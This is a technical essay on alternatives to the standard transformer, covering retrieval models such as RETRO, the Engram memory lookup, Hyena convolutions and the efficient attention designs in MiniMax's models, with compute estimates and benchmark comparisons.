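Norlund and colleagues tested only one small model, on about 2.5 per cent as much data as DeepMind had used, and their baseline was the same model with retrieval switched off. Overlap also isn't always a fault, since a search should find a passage that contains the answer to a question. But their result weakens the comparison with models 25 times larger. An ordinary model with a much lower loss is usually better at many other things too, but this may not be true of a model that lowers its loss by reproducing fragments.

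### NVIDIA's larger versions

DeepMind hadn't released RETRO's code or weights. Wang, Ping and colleagues rebuilt the design at NVIDIA for *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), with up to 9.5 billion parameters and a database of 330 billion tokens. They also trained ordinary GPT models on the same data for the same number of steps, and tested both kinds on tasks as well as on loss.

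At 1.5 billion parameters, retrieval reduced perplexity from 10.18 to 8.10, which is about a 10 per cent lower loss, but training took about 25 per cent more GPU time. Under the example scaling law used earlier, where loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05, that much extra compute would lower an ordinary model's loss by only about 1 per cent, so retrieval was a much better use of it, judged by loss.

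But average accuracy on nine standard tasks rose by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, depending on the model's size. The largest RETRO did worse than the largest GPT on five of the nine tasks and better on three. In open-ended writing, it repeated itself less and made somewhat fewer factual errors.

For questions that need facts, it mattered a great deal where the passages entered the model. Wang and colleagues built a variant, RETRO++, that puts the most relevant passage directly in the main network's input and sends the rest through the encoder. After fine-tuning, the models scored as follows on Natural Questions:

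| Model | Where the passages go | Exact answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | No passages | 36.1 |
| RETRO, NVIDIA's version | Encoder | 40.9 |
| RETRO, DeepMind's version | Encoder | 45.5 |
| GPT | Input | 50.9 |
| RETRO++ | Best one in the input, the rest in the encoder | 54.1 |

An ordinary GPT with passages in its input beat both versions of the original RETRO. Pretraining with retrieval still helped, since RETRO++ scored 3.2 points higher than that GPT, but moving a single passage into the input gained 13.2 points.

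The largest version followed in October 2023. *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) added RETRO layers to a GPT model with 43 billion parameters, which NVIDIA had trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 100 billion tokens with retrieval. The enlarged model had 48 billion parameters and could search 1.2 trillion tokens. Training it took only 2.58 per cent more GPU time than training a GPT model on the same total amount of text, and its advantage over GPT in perplexity was as large as at 8 billion parameters.

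The group then trained both models to follow instructions and gave both the same passages in their prompts. On average, the RETRO-trained model scored 7 per cent higher on eight short-answer question sets, 10 per cent higher on four sets needing answers of a few sentences, and 16 per cent higher on three summarisation tasks. These gains are relative, and the summarisation average comes mostly from one task with a gain of 39 per cent, while the other two gained less than 5 per cent each.

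These scores come from a model with the retrieval encoder switched off. Wang and colleagues found that removing it made no real difference, and the average on the questions with short answers was slightly better without it (a gain of 7 per cent instead of 6). Training with retrieval seems to have taught the main network to use passages well enough that the special layers were no longer necessary. The best evidence for RETRO at scale therefore supports it as a method of training an ordinary transformer.

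### Passages in the prompt

In the rival approach, a separate search system finds relevant passages, the software pastes them into the prompt before the question, and the model reads them with its normal attention. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the general method retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, although in their version they fine-tuned the model together with part of the search system. In 2021, OpenAI trained a GPT model, WebGPT, to use a web search engine.

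Putting retrieved passages in the prompt worked poorly at first. When NVIDIA's researchers added the top retrieved passage to the prompt of a GPT model without any fine-tuning, accuracy on the standard tasks fell to around 24.5 per cent, apparently because irrelevant text influenced the model's output too much. Prompts also had limited room. Twenty passages of 128 tokens each would not have fit in RETRO's 2,048-token input, but its encoder could read them one at a time. Both problems shrank as developers trained models to follow instructions and extended their inputs, in some cases to a million tokens. Developers had other reasons for making these changes, so retrieval in the prompt improved with almost no extra work.

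Adding retrieved text to the prompt was much easier to adopt than RETRO. It works with any model, including one available only through an API, and the operator can replace the search system without retraining the model. RETRO ties the model to a chunk length, a type of search key and a set of extra layers. A laboratory that changes its training data also has to find the neighbours of every new chunk before training.

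A model that uses search as a tool can read the first results and then search again with a better query. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 describes two approaches to search in the company's chatbot. The quick mode puts search results in the prompt, while in the reasoning mode the model calls search as a tool and chooses when to search and which pages to open. The second approach consistently gave better answers, especially to complex questions, and cost only slightly more.

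No known frontier run and no leading open-weight model has used RETRO's encoder and chunked cross-attention. The original 7.5-billion-parameter model took roughly 2 to 3 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-3 a year earlier. The 48-billion-parameter version took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in total, about the same as GPT-3, but came more than three years after it. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, which implies a more than hundredfold increase over that period.

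### Memory layers

Another line of work kept lookup that takes little compute but replaced the text database with memory layers. A memory layer holds a large table of keys and values that the model learns during training, and each token uses only a few of them. This stores facts in the model's parameters again, but the parameters a token doesn't use require almost no computation.

*Memory Layers at Scale*, a paper from Meta, describes a simple version, in which the layer takes the place of the small network that normally follows attention. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) gives the lookup in three steps for a query vector q, a table of keys K and a table of values V:

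I = the positions of the k largest entries of Kq

s = softmax(K_I q)

y = s V_I

This is attention restricted to the k best matches, except that the keys and values are fixed after training rather than computed from the current text. Sparse access memory, the 2016 version of the neural Turing machine, also read only the few rows most similar to its key. Meta's tables had several million entries.

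Comparing a query with millions of keys would cancel out the reduction in computation. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) had solved this problem by building each key from two halves. A thousand first halves and a thousand second halves make a million keys, but the layer can find the best matches by scoring the 2,000 halves and then combining the top few from each list. In that paper, a 12-layer transformer with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast.

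### Engram

Engram, which DeepSeek published with Peking University in January 2026, simplifies the lookup further. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argued in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that transformers waste layers on recognising fixed phrases. In an example they took from earlier research, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents "Wales" as a country in its first few layers, then as part of a title, and identifies the person only in the sixth layer. A table could supply the same information in one step.

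For each token, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, after merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple". It passes each short phrase through eight hash functions, simple formulas that turn the phrase into row numbers in eight tables. Different phrases sometimes share a row, but they are very unlikely to share all eight. Engram joins the rows it finds into one vector e and computes a key k = W_K e and a value v = W_V e. A gate then decides how much of the value to use:

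α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

h ← h + αv

Here h is the model's current vector for the token, d is its length, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If the scaled product is 3, the gate lets 95 per cent of the value through, and if it is −3, only 5 per cent. The gate can therefore suppress an entry that doesn't fit the context. The original design also applies a short convolution to the result. In the trained model, the gate opened at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

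Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model that had the same total number of parameters, used the same number of parameters per token and was trained on the same 262 billion tokens. They cut Engram's routed experts from 72 to 55 to make room for 5.7 billion parameters of memory. A third model had a larger memory and more parameters overall.

| Test | Experts only, 27B | Engram, 27B | Engram, 40B |
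|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile | 1.960 | 1.950 | 1.942 |
| PopQA (facts), % | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts), % | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions), % | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), % | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval (programming), % | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The gain on the reasoning test was larger than the gains on the two tests of facts, which is odd for a memory. Cheng and colleagues think the lookup frees the early layers for other work. As evidence, they found that the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without Engram. The memory does still hold facts, because when they switched it off in the trained model, the model kept only 29 per cent of its score on TriviaQA but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension.

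The saving in training compute is modest. The Engram model reached the other model's final loss after 46,000 steps instead of 50,000, a saving of 8 per cent, and each of these runs used only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. It may matter more that Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the model uses them. An 8-billion-parameter model ran only 2.8 per cent slower with a 100-billion-parameter table stored outside the GPU.

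### Which DeepSeek models contain it

DeepSeek-V4, from April 2026, does not contain Engram, though secondary accounts disagree about this. The architecture section of DeepSeek's own report on V4 doesn't include it, and the conclusion mentions "more sparse embedding modules", citing the Engram paper, as something to explore in the future.

DeepSeek released its first flagship with Engram in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model has 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion others. The Engram parameters are in two modules, each with 24 tables of about 16 million rows, and the phrases are now two to four tokens long. DeepSeek dropped the short convolution because its benefit didn't justify the added complexity. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), a study of how to compress such tables, describes the same layout.

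Alibaba's Qwen team had introduced a similar layer a month earlier, with 51 billion parameters in tables outside the accelerator. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that larger tables kept lowering the loss but task accuracy stopped improving. NVIDIA had seen a similar gap between loss and accuracy with RETRO. *NGM* (2026) lists several other recent models with learned lookup tables, including LongCat-Flash-Lite.

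Engram meets the open-weight rule. It makes up about a quarter of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's parameters, and DeepSeek reports reasoning scores comparable to those of the best open models. How much Engram contributes to those scores is unclear, because DeepSeek also changed the attention, the training data and much else. The model does not meet the strict rule. Training it, with 16 billion active parameters, on 45 trillion tokens took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4.

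Engram's success isn't evidence for RETRO's approach, because Engram looks up learned vectors by exact phrase rather than retrieving passages of text. Cheng and colleagues trace the idea to older word-sequence embeddings such as fastText, from 2017. Engram reached a flagship model eight months after its first paper, but about nine years after fastText.

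## Hyena and long convolutions, from 2023

Hyena removes attention altogether, whereas RETRO and Engram keep the transformer's attention and add a lookup. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier kinds of efficient attention needed some ordinary attention layers alongside them to match a transformer. They wanted an operation that would reach the same quality without any attention layers, and whose computation would grow as n log n for n tokens instead of n².

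Hyena builds on the convolution, which is fast but lacks much of what makes attention useful. A convolution's weights are the same for every text, it reaches only as far as its filter, and a longer filter normally needs more parameters. Hyena was designed to remove these limits while keeping the speed.

### How the operator works

The most common version, of order two, has five steps:

1. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v, as in attention. A filter three tokens wide then mixes each of these with its neighbours.
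2. A small network generates two filters, h¹ and h², each as long as the text. It takes a distance as input and returns the filter's weight for tokens that far back. The filter can therefore grow without extra parameters.
3. The layer convolves the values with h¹.
4. It multiplies the result at each position by the key there, element by element. This is called gating.
5. It convolves the gated result with h² and multiplies by the query.

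For a single channel (one entry of each vector), this gives

z_t = k_t Σ_{s≤t} h¹_{t−s} v_s

y_t = q_t Σ_{s≤t} h²_{t−s} z_s

Higher orders repeat the convolution and gating with more projections of the input. H3, a 2022 design by some of the same researchers, is a special case of order-two Hyena in which the filters come from a state-space model.

When the filter is as long as the text, computing the convolution directly takes about n²/2 multiplications per channel for n tokens, or about 2 billion for 65,536 tokens. The fast Fourier transform avoids most of them. It converts the filter and the input into frequencies, where convolution becomes element-by-element multiplication, and then converts the result back. By the paper's formula, this takes about 5 million operations for the same text.

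Substituting the first equation into the second shows how the layer imitates attention. The output is a weighted sum of values, y_t = Σ_s A(t, s) v_s, with

A(t, s) = q_t Σ_m h²_{t−m} k_m h¹_{m−s}

where m runs from s to t. The weights A(t, s) depend on the text because q and k do, although the filters are fixed after training. The layer never has to build this table.

In an example with three tokens, the values are 5, 7 and 2. The filter h¹ shifts them one place forward, giving 0, 5 and 7. Multiplying these by keys of 0, 1 and 0 leaves only the 5. The filter h² computes a running sum, which carries the 5 to the third token, where multiplying by a query of 1 keeps it in the output. The third token has therefore read the first token's value. With the same filters and query but keys of 0, 0 and 1, the third token reads the second token's value, 7, instead.

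### Results in 2023

Poli and colleagues used associative recall, the cue-and-answer task from the 2014 experiments with neural Turing machines, to guide Hyena's design. They trained two-layer networks of width 64 on 2,000 examples with 30 symbols. Hyena got every answer right on sequences of 30,000 and 64,000 tokens, and 97.2 per cent right at 131,000. A transformer with FlashAttention scored 32.4 and 26.7 per cent at the first two lengths and ran out of memory at the third. Its low scores were partly due to the small training set, since Poli and colleagues noted that transformers can solve the long versions with enough data.

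On WikiText-103, a Hyena model with 125 million parameters had a perplexity of 18.6, the same as a transformer of that size. Models from the first wave of efficient attention did much worse on this test, with perplexities of 25.6 for both the Reformer and linear attention and 26.8 for the Performer.

The main result comes from the Pile:

| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity | Training compute (FLOP) |
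|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 355 million parameters | 15 billion | 9.1 | 4.77 × 10¹⁹ |
| Hyena, 355 million parameters | 15 billion | 9.2 | 3.93 × 10¹⁹ |

The paper describes this as matching GPT with 20 per cent less compute. The exact saving is 18 per cent, and Hyena's perplexity is slightly higher, at 9.2. Under the example scaling law used earlier, GPT could have reached 9.2 with about 9 per cent less compute than it used, which would halve the saving. Because the perplexities are rounded to one decimal place, the true saving could be anywhere from zero to 18 per cent.

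The saving would also shrink in a larger model, as with other kinds of efficient attention. For a 2,048-token sequence, comparing tokens adds 33 per cent to the rest of a layer's arithmetic at this model's width of 1,024, but only 3 per cent at GPT-3's width. Poli and colleagues acknowledged that the gain depends on the ratio of model width to sequence length.

Although a Hyena layer does less arithmetic than standard attention, it only matched the speed of standard attention at 2,048 tokens, about the length used in training, and it was slower than FlashAttention until somewhere between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The Fourier transform it relies on uses a GPU less efficiently than large matrix multiplications do. Hyena was twice as fast as FlashAttention at 8,192 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000. Growth rates alone would turn a twofold lead at 8,192 tokens into roughly a 13-fold lead at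 64,000, so details of the code probably explain part of the 100-fold lead.

The longest training run, of a 153-million-parameter model on 137 billion tokens, took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/2,500 of the compute used to train GPT-3. Poli and colleagues wrote that attention "may not be all we need", but presented the results as promising only for models below a billion parameters.

### The recall gap

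Hyena's inventors found that designs that did better on their recall task also had a lower loss on the Pile, and suggested that such small tests might predict performance at scale. Ten months later, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), a group that included two of Hyena's inventors, reported in *Zoology* that the test had been too easy. They trained 17 language models on the Pile, using attention, Hyena and several other designs that combine convolutions with gating.

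"Zoology" (2023) measured recall in ordinary text using pairs of consecutive tokens that occur twice in a passage. If a surname follows "Tim" early in an article, a model that reads "Tim" again can predict the surname by looking back. The paper excluded pairs that had appeared more than 1,250 times in training, because a model could have memorised those. The second tokens of the remaining pairs made up 6.4 per cent of the text.

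| Size of Hyena model | Perplexity, attention | Perplexity, Hyena | Recall tokens, attention | Recall tokens, Hyena | Share of the gap due to recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 12.99 | 15.13 | 2.41 | 9.00 | 61 |
| 160 million | 11.01 | 11.60 | 2.16 | 5.00 | 100 |
| 358 million | 9.44 | 10.07 | 1.98 | 3.83 | 98 |
| 1.4 billion | 8.19 | 9.65 | 1.91 | 3.43 | 40 |

An attention model with about 70 million parameters predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model 20 times its size (2.41 against 3.43, where lower is better). At the smaller sizes, recall accounted for an average of 82 per cent of the gap between the convolutional designs and attention.

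That average is the paper's headline figure, but the last row doesn't fit it well. At 1.4 billion parameters, the total gap was wider than at 358 million, and 60 per cent of it came from other tokens. The 98 per cent also looks too high, since the perplexities in the same row imply about 70 per cent. The largest size had only one pair of models, trained on 50 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, so the comparison across sizes doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, Hyena probably had weaknesses at scale besides recall.

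These results also seem to contradict the original ones. After training on 10 billion tokens, Poli and colleagues measured a perplexity of 9.8 for both designs at about this size, while Arora and colleagues measured 9.44 for attention and 10.07 for Hyena. The later study used a stronger transformer, with improvements from Meta's Llama models, and trained every design with the same recipe. The transformer's better score accounts for more than half of the new gap.

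### Why fixed filters struggle with recall

Suppose a text reads A 4 B 3 C 6 and then gives the cues C, A and B. The correct answers are 6, 4 and 3, but they lie at different distances from their cues. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that reaches all three distances also collects tokens that belong to other cues:

| Cue | Correct answer | Distance back | Collected from 1, 5 and 6 places back |
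|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 1 | 6, 4, A |
| A | 4 | 6 | C, B, 4 |
| B | 3 | 5 | A, 3, B |

A gate can block the letters, but the first cue still receives both 6 and 4. The pairs in the next text will also be at different distances. Attention compares the cue with each earlier token directly, so the distance doesn't matter.

A convolutional model can get around this by giving different distances or symbols their own channels, but it then needs more channels as the text grows. In synthetic tests with many cues and a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, two-layer convolutional models passed 90 per cent accuracy only when their width, or number of channels, was at least the length of the text. Attention models with a width of 64 solved the task at every length tested, up to 512 tokens. The earlier tests had used a single cue at the end and a vocabulary of at most about 40 symbols, fewer than the model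 had channels.

The theory in *Zoology* supports the same conclusion, although its results for convolutions only show that certain constructions work and don't rule out smaller ones. One construction solves the task with fixed filters. Its parameter count grows roughly with the length of the text, and its layer count grows slowly with it. If the filters can depend on the input, a constant number of layers is enough, provided the pairs occur at a limited number of distances. However, such filters are hard to build for a model that must not look ahead.

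Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a simple convolutional model with about 350 million parameters. Its perplexity fell from 11.01 to 8.59, below the pure transformer's 9.44, and it used 18 per cent less compute than the transformer. Perplexity was 9.54 when the attention layers worked only on tokens that had already occurred in the text, and 12.94 when they worked on random tokens. This suggests that attention's contribution came largely from recall, and that three layers were enough to provide it.

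### StripedHyena

In December 2023, Together AI released StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter language model that alternates Hyena layers with attention. *Paving the way to efficient architectures* (Together AI, 2023) reports that mixtures of layer types beat uniform designs at every compute budget the company tried. Using attention meant giving up the original aim of doing without it, but the model was competitive with good transformers of the same size. It averaged 27.5 on three tests with long documents, compared with 24.2 for Mistral 7B, though most of that lead came from one summarisation test and StripedHyena scored lower than Mistral on another of the three.

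The speed advantage was much smaller than early timings of single layers had suggested. Training on one 128,000-token sequence at a time was a little over 50 per cent faster than with an optimised transformer. The model's cache for generating text was less than half the size of the transformer's. Together AI built the model by grafting Hyena and transformer parts together during training, so its scores don't show how well the design learns from scratch.

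Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, gave reasons why hybrids of this generation hadn't replaced the transformer. Designs with a fixed-size memory, such as linear attention and state-space models, save time only on very long texts, where their quality also falls furthest behind. At the shorter lengths that laboratories use for most training, they are usually slower. They are also designed to handle recall but still need attention for it, so part of the network duplicates work.

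### Evo and Evo 2

Hyena's best use was in modeling DNA. A genome has no words, so models often process it one letter at a time, and the sequences are very long. The review *Transformer models in genomics* describes HyenaDNA, an attention-free model that could process up to a million letters, about 500 times as many as earlier models with full attention.

Evo, from the Arc Institute and its collaborators, applied StripedHyena to the genomes of bacteria and other single-celled organisms. According to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*, it had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion letters of DNA, which implies about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The team first trained more than 300 models with up to a billion parameters, and Arc Institute's *Evo* reports that transformers improved less with scale than StripedHyena when trained on single letters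 of DNA.

Evo 2 followed in February 2025 with a new design, StripedHyena 2, which uses filters of three lengths: about seven DNA letters, 128 letters, and the whole sequence. Ku and colleagues compared several arrangements of these filters in models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion letters.

| Repeating block of layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 3.09 |
| Three long filters | 2.87 |
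| Two short filters and one long | 2.88 |
| One short, one medium and one long | 2.83 |

All three convolutional versions also contained five attention layers. Replacing two thirds of the long filters with short ones barely changed the perplexity and made training much faster, so the long convolution, Hyena's most distinctive part, contributed less than its inventors had expected. Short filters can also be computed as ordinary matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. At 40 billion parameters, Ku and colleagues measured training speeds 1.2 to 2.9 times those of an optimised transformer, and training was faster even on short sequences.

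The transformer may have been at a disadvantage in such comparisons. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) compared billion-parameter transformers with Evo 2-style models of the same size on DNA. The transformers repeatedly failed partway through training until the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth of its original value. A transformer recipe developed for text evidently needs retuning for DNA, and without it, any architecture compared with the transformer would look better.

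Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report that the largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters. The usual estimate gives

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about seven times GPT-3's training compute. The model reads up to a million letters at once and can predict which mutations are likely to cause disease, including in the breast cancer gene BRCA1, without training on labelled examples. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* calls it the largest AI model in biology up to that time.

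It would be odd to call Hyena a failure, because there is better evidence that it scales than there ever was for capsules, neural Turing machines or most kinds of efficient attention. Training Evo 2 took more than 10,000 times the compute of any run in the original Hyena paper, and the advantage over transformers that the team had measured in small DNA models persisted at 7 billion parameters.

Evo 2 doesn't meet the strict rule, because it isn't a general-purpose model and its compute was less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4, which came out later the same year. The open-weight rule is less clear, since Evo 2 has downloadable weights and leads its field, so it would pass on a literal reading. But that rule stands in for missing evidence about general-purpose models, so the stricter reading seems better, and under it Hyena does not yet qualify. A forecaster should count Hyena as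 a success after two years if the question was whether a new design would be useful to somebody at large scale, but not if the question was when it would take over language models. In either case, the model that reached 40 billion parameters was a hybrid that included attention.

### Short filters in language models

The short filter is the part of Hyena that has lasted best in language models. Ku and colleagues credit Hyena with introducing short filters on the queries, keys and values of gated convolutions, and note that other recent designs adopted them.

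Liquid AI, where Hyena's first author, Michael Poli, also works, went further with its LFM2 models in 2025. Most of their layers are gated convolutions with a filter three tokens wide, and the rest use attention. The version with 2.6 billion parameters uses attention in 8 of its 30 layers. The largest version has 8.3 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion are active for each token.

Liquid AI chose this layout with an automated search that measured quality as well as speed and memory use on real hardware. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) states that once a few attention layers handle long-range lookup, short convolutions are enough, and adding long convolutions, linear attention or state-space layers brought no benefit. The search covered small models meant to run quickly on limited hardware, so the best mix for larger models might be different.

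LFM2 doesn't settle Hyena's status under either rule. Its models are far smaller than the leading open-weight ones, and even with 20 trillion training tokens, none would have used more compute than GPT-3. It is also doubtful that they descend from Hyena, because gated convolutions with short filters date from a 2017 language model by Yann Dauphin and colleagues, six years before Hyena.

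## Efficient attention in large models, 2020 to 2026

Hyena has not reached a frontier language model, but the Sparse Transformer, a design from the first wave of efficient attention, did so quickly. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes layers that alternate between full attention and a banded sparse pattern similar to the Sparse Transformer's. In a banded layer, each token attends only to tokens close behind it. OpenAI had published the Sparse Transformer 13 months earlier, so under the strict rule its lag was about one year, compared with three for the transformer.

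GPT-3's sparse attention layers can't have saved much compute, since attention took less than 3 per cent of the training total. Making half the layers sparse would have cut that total by 1.5 per cent at most. The model could easily have done without them, even if a forecaster counts the design as a frontier success.

Banded attention layers later became common under the name sliding-window attention. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) treats the two as the same pattern. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists recent models from OpenAI and Xiaomi's MiMo team that use sliding windows in some layers and full attention in the others.

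### MiniMax's linear attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax released flagship models with three different kinds of attention in about a year and a half. The first, described in *MiniMax-01* (2025), relied mostly on lightning attention, a form of linear attention. A GPU can in principle compute linear attention's running sums for all positions in parallel, but in practice this step is slow. Lightning attention avoids most of it by cutting the text into blocks. For block t it computes

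O_t = [(Q_t K_tᵀ) ⊙ M] V_t + Q_t S

S ← S + K_tᵀ V_t

The first term compares the tokens within a block directly, with a mask M that hides later tokens. The second term uses the running sum S to account for all tokens before the block. With a fixed block size, computation grows in proportion to text length.

MiniMax trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. Lightning attention did about as well as softmax attention on most tasks but was poor at finding a sentence hidden in a long text. A hybrid that used softmax attention in every eighth layer solved this. At 3 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 98.0 on the hidden-sentence test, while hybrids with sliding windows in place of lightning attention scored between 41 and 58. With 28 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, the hybrid beat pure softmax attention on six of eight benchmarks.

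The team also fitted scaling laws, which give a real example of curves that converge:

Softmax: L = 3.7087 C^(−0.0798)

Hybrid: L = 3.4797 C^(−0.0763)

The compute C appears to be in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each), since that unit reproduces the model sizes. At the largest budget tested, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a softmax model would need 1.8 times as much compute to match the hybrid. At 10²⁶ FLOP it would need only 1.2 times as much, and the curves cross near 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Extrapolating that far from models of up to 7 billion parameters is unreliable, but the hybrid's lead was already shrinking within the range MiniMax tested.

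The full model, MiniMax-Text-01, had 456 billion parameters, with 45.9 billion active for each token. Ten of its 80 layers used softmax attention, and it could accept inputs of a million tokens. MiniMax called it the first successful use of linear attention at large scale and traced the basic idea to a 2016 paper. The model meets the open-weight rule about nine years after that paper and four and a half years after the version by Katharopoulos and colleagues.

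*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that MiniMax built on the same network and released in June. M1 used about a quarter as many operations as DeepSeek's R1 to write 100,000 tokens. This also reduced the cost of reinforcement learning, because the model has to write many long answers during that training. The full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 GPUs, which would cost about $535,000 to rent.

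At first the model's rewards stopped rising. The training software and the text-generation software assigned different probabilities to the same tokens, which in theory should have matched. MiniMax traced the error to very large values in the output layer and fixed it by using higher precision there. The team had not seen this error in smaller models with softmax attention, although lightning attention itself was not the cause.

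### The return to full attention

M2, which MiniMax released on 27 October 2025, switched to full attention in all 62 layers. According to Willison (2025), Artificial Analysis ranked it as the best open-weight model at the time. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in the blog post *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* According to Sun, the hybrid had looked just as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time and in MiniMax's smaller experiments, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning.

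The team then built substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But they did not know whether those tests would still predict a larger model's performance, or what other weaknesses they had missed. Harder tasks also take more compute to tell a real difference from noise. Sun noted the irony of this, since laboratories study efficient attention because compute is limited.

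There were practical problems as well. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens. To realise that saving, MiniMax needed solutions to three problems:

- Linear attention is more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, which developers use to save memory and time.
- Servers save work by reusing the cache for text that several requests share. They can cut a KV cache off at any token, but a running sum mixes together everything the model has read.
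- In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. If the large model rejects some, the server has to restore an earlier running sum.

Sun thought all three were solvable, but the software for full attention already handled them.

Neither Sun's post nor the technical report gives figures for the hybrid's reasoning deficit. The figures in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) come from a different experiment, in which MiniMax replaced some of M2's full attention with sliding windows:

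| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER word extraction, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER word extraction, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating a language explained in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

In the word-extraction test, the model has to pick out the most common words in a long list. A laboratory that ran only the first three tests would have concluded that the windows did no harm. After fine-tuning, the version with windows also did worse on most tests of long agent tasks, although it did better on two.

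This experiment is weaker evidence against sliding windows than the table suggests, because MiniMax added them to a model that had already been trained with full attention. Sun thought that the attention heads that look up earlier text form early in training and that later training can hardly change them. He recommended OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and Meta's CWM to readers interested in models with sliding windows. Linear attention also remains in use, combined with full attention in Alibaba's Qwen models.

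### M3 and learned block selection

In June 2026 MiniMax changed its attention design again with M3, which uses sparse attention but learns which parts of the text to attend to. Lai and colleagues kept the softmax to reuse as much existing software as possible. This choice avoids much of the trouble with linear attention.

M3's query heads work in groups that share keys and values. Each group also has a small index query, and each token has a small index key. For query token i, the layer works as follows:

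1. It scores every earlier token j with the index vectors, s(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d.
2. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and gives each block the highest score of any token in it.
3. It keeps the 16 best blocks, always including the one that contains token i.
4. It applies ordinary softmax attention to the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048 of them.

Picking the top 16 blocks has no useful gradient. Zaremba and Sutskever faced the same obstacle with their moving tape head and turned to reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues took a simpler approach and trained the index vectors to match the main attention, using a penalty that grows when the two spread their weight differently over the selected tokens. During a warm-up period the model still used full attention, so the index vectors could learn to match it before they were used to select blocks.

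The index still compares each token with every earlier one. With n tokens, the main costs per token and layer are

Full attention: 2 H d n

M3's attention: G d′ n + 4 H d × 2,048

where H is the number of query heads, d their width, G the number of groups and d′ the width of the index vectors. The test model had 64 heads of width 128 in four groups. The table assumes an index width of 128, which reproduces the reduction that Lai and colleagues reported at a million tokens.

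| Tokens | Full attention (million operations) | Index (million) | Selected blocks (million) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 67 | 2 | 67 | none |
| 32,768 | 537 | 17 | 67 | 6.4× |
| 131,072 | 2,147 | 67 | 67 | 16.0× |
| 1,048,576 | 17,180 | 537 | 67 | 28.4× |

At 4,096 tokens, the length of Longformer's passages, the design saves no work. At a million tokens, the index accounts for almost nine tenths of the work that remains. Because the index's work keeps growing with length, the design can never reduce the total by more than a factor of 32.

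Measured speeds improved by a smaller factor than the operation count. At a million tokens, the test model processed a prompt 14.2 times as fast as with full attention and generated text 7.6 times as fast. MiniMax's figures for M3 itself compare it with the previous generation, which had a different network and a context limit of 192,000 tokens. By that comparison, M3 processes prompts over 9 times as fast, generates text over 15 times as fast, and uses a twentieth of the compute per token.

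The evidence on quality is better than anything available in 2020. Lai and colleagues trained two models with 109 billion parameters (6 billion active) on 3 trillion tokens, one with full attention and one with M3's sparse attention. Each run took about 10²³ FLOP. The sparse model scored higher on 24 of the 30 benchmarks they listed, though many of the differences were small. A third model switched to sparse attention late in training and stayed close to the full-attention model on most tests. After further training on long texts, it scored 72.12 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.00 for the full-attention model.

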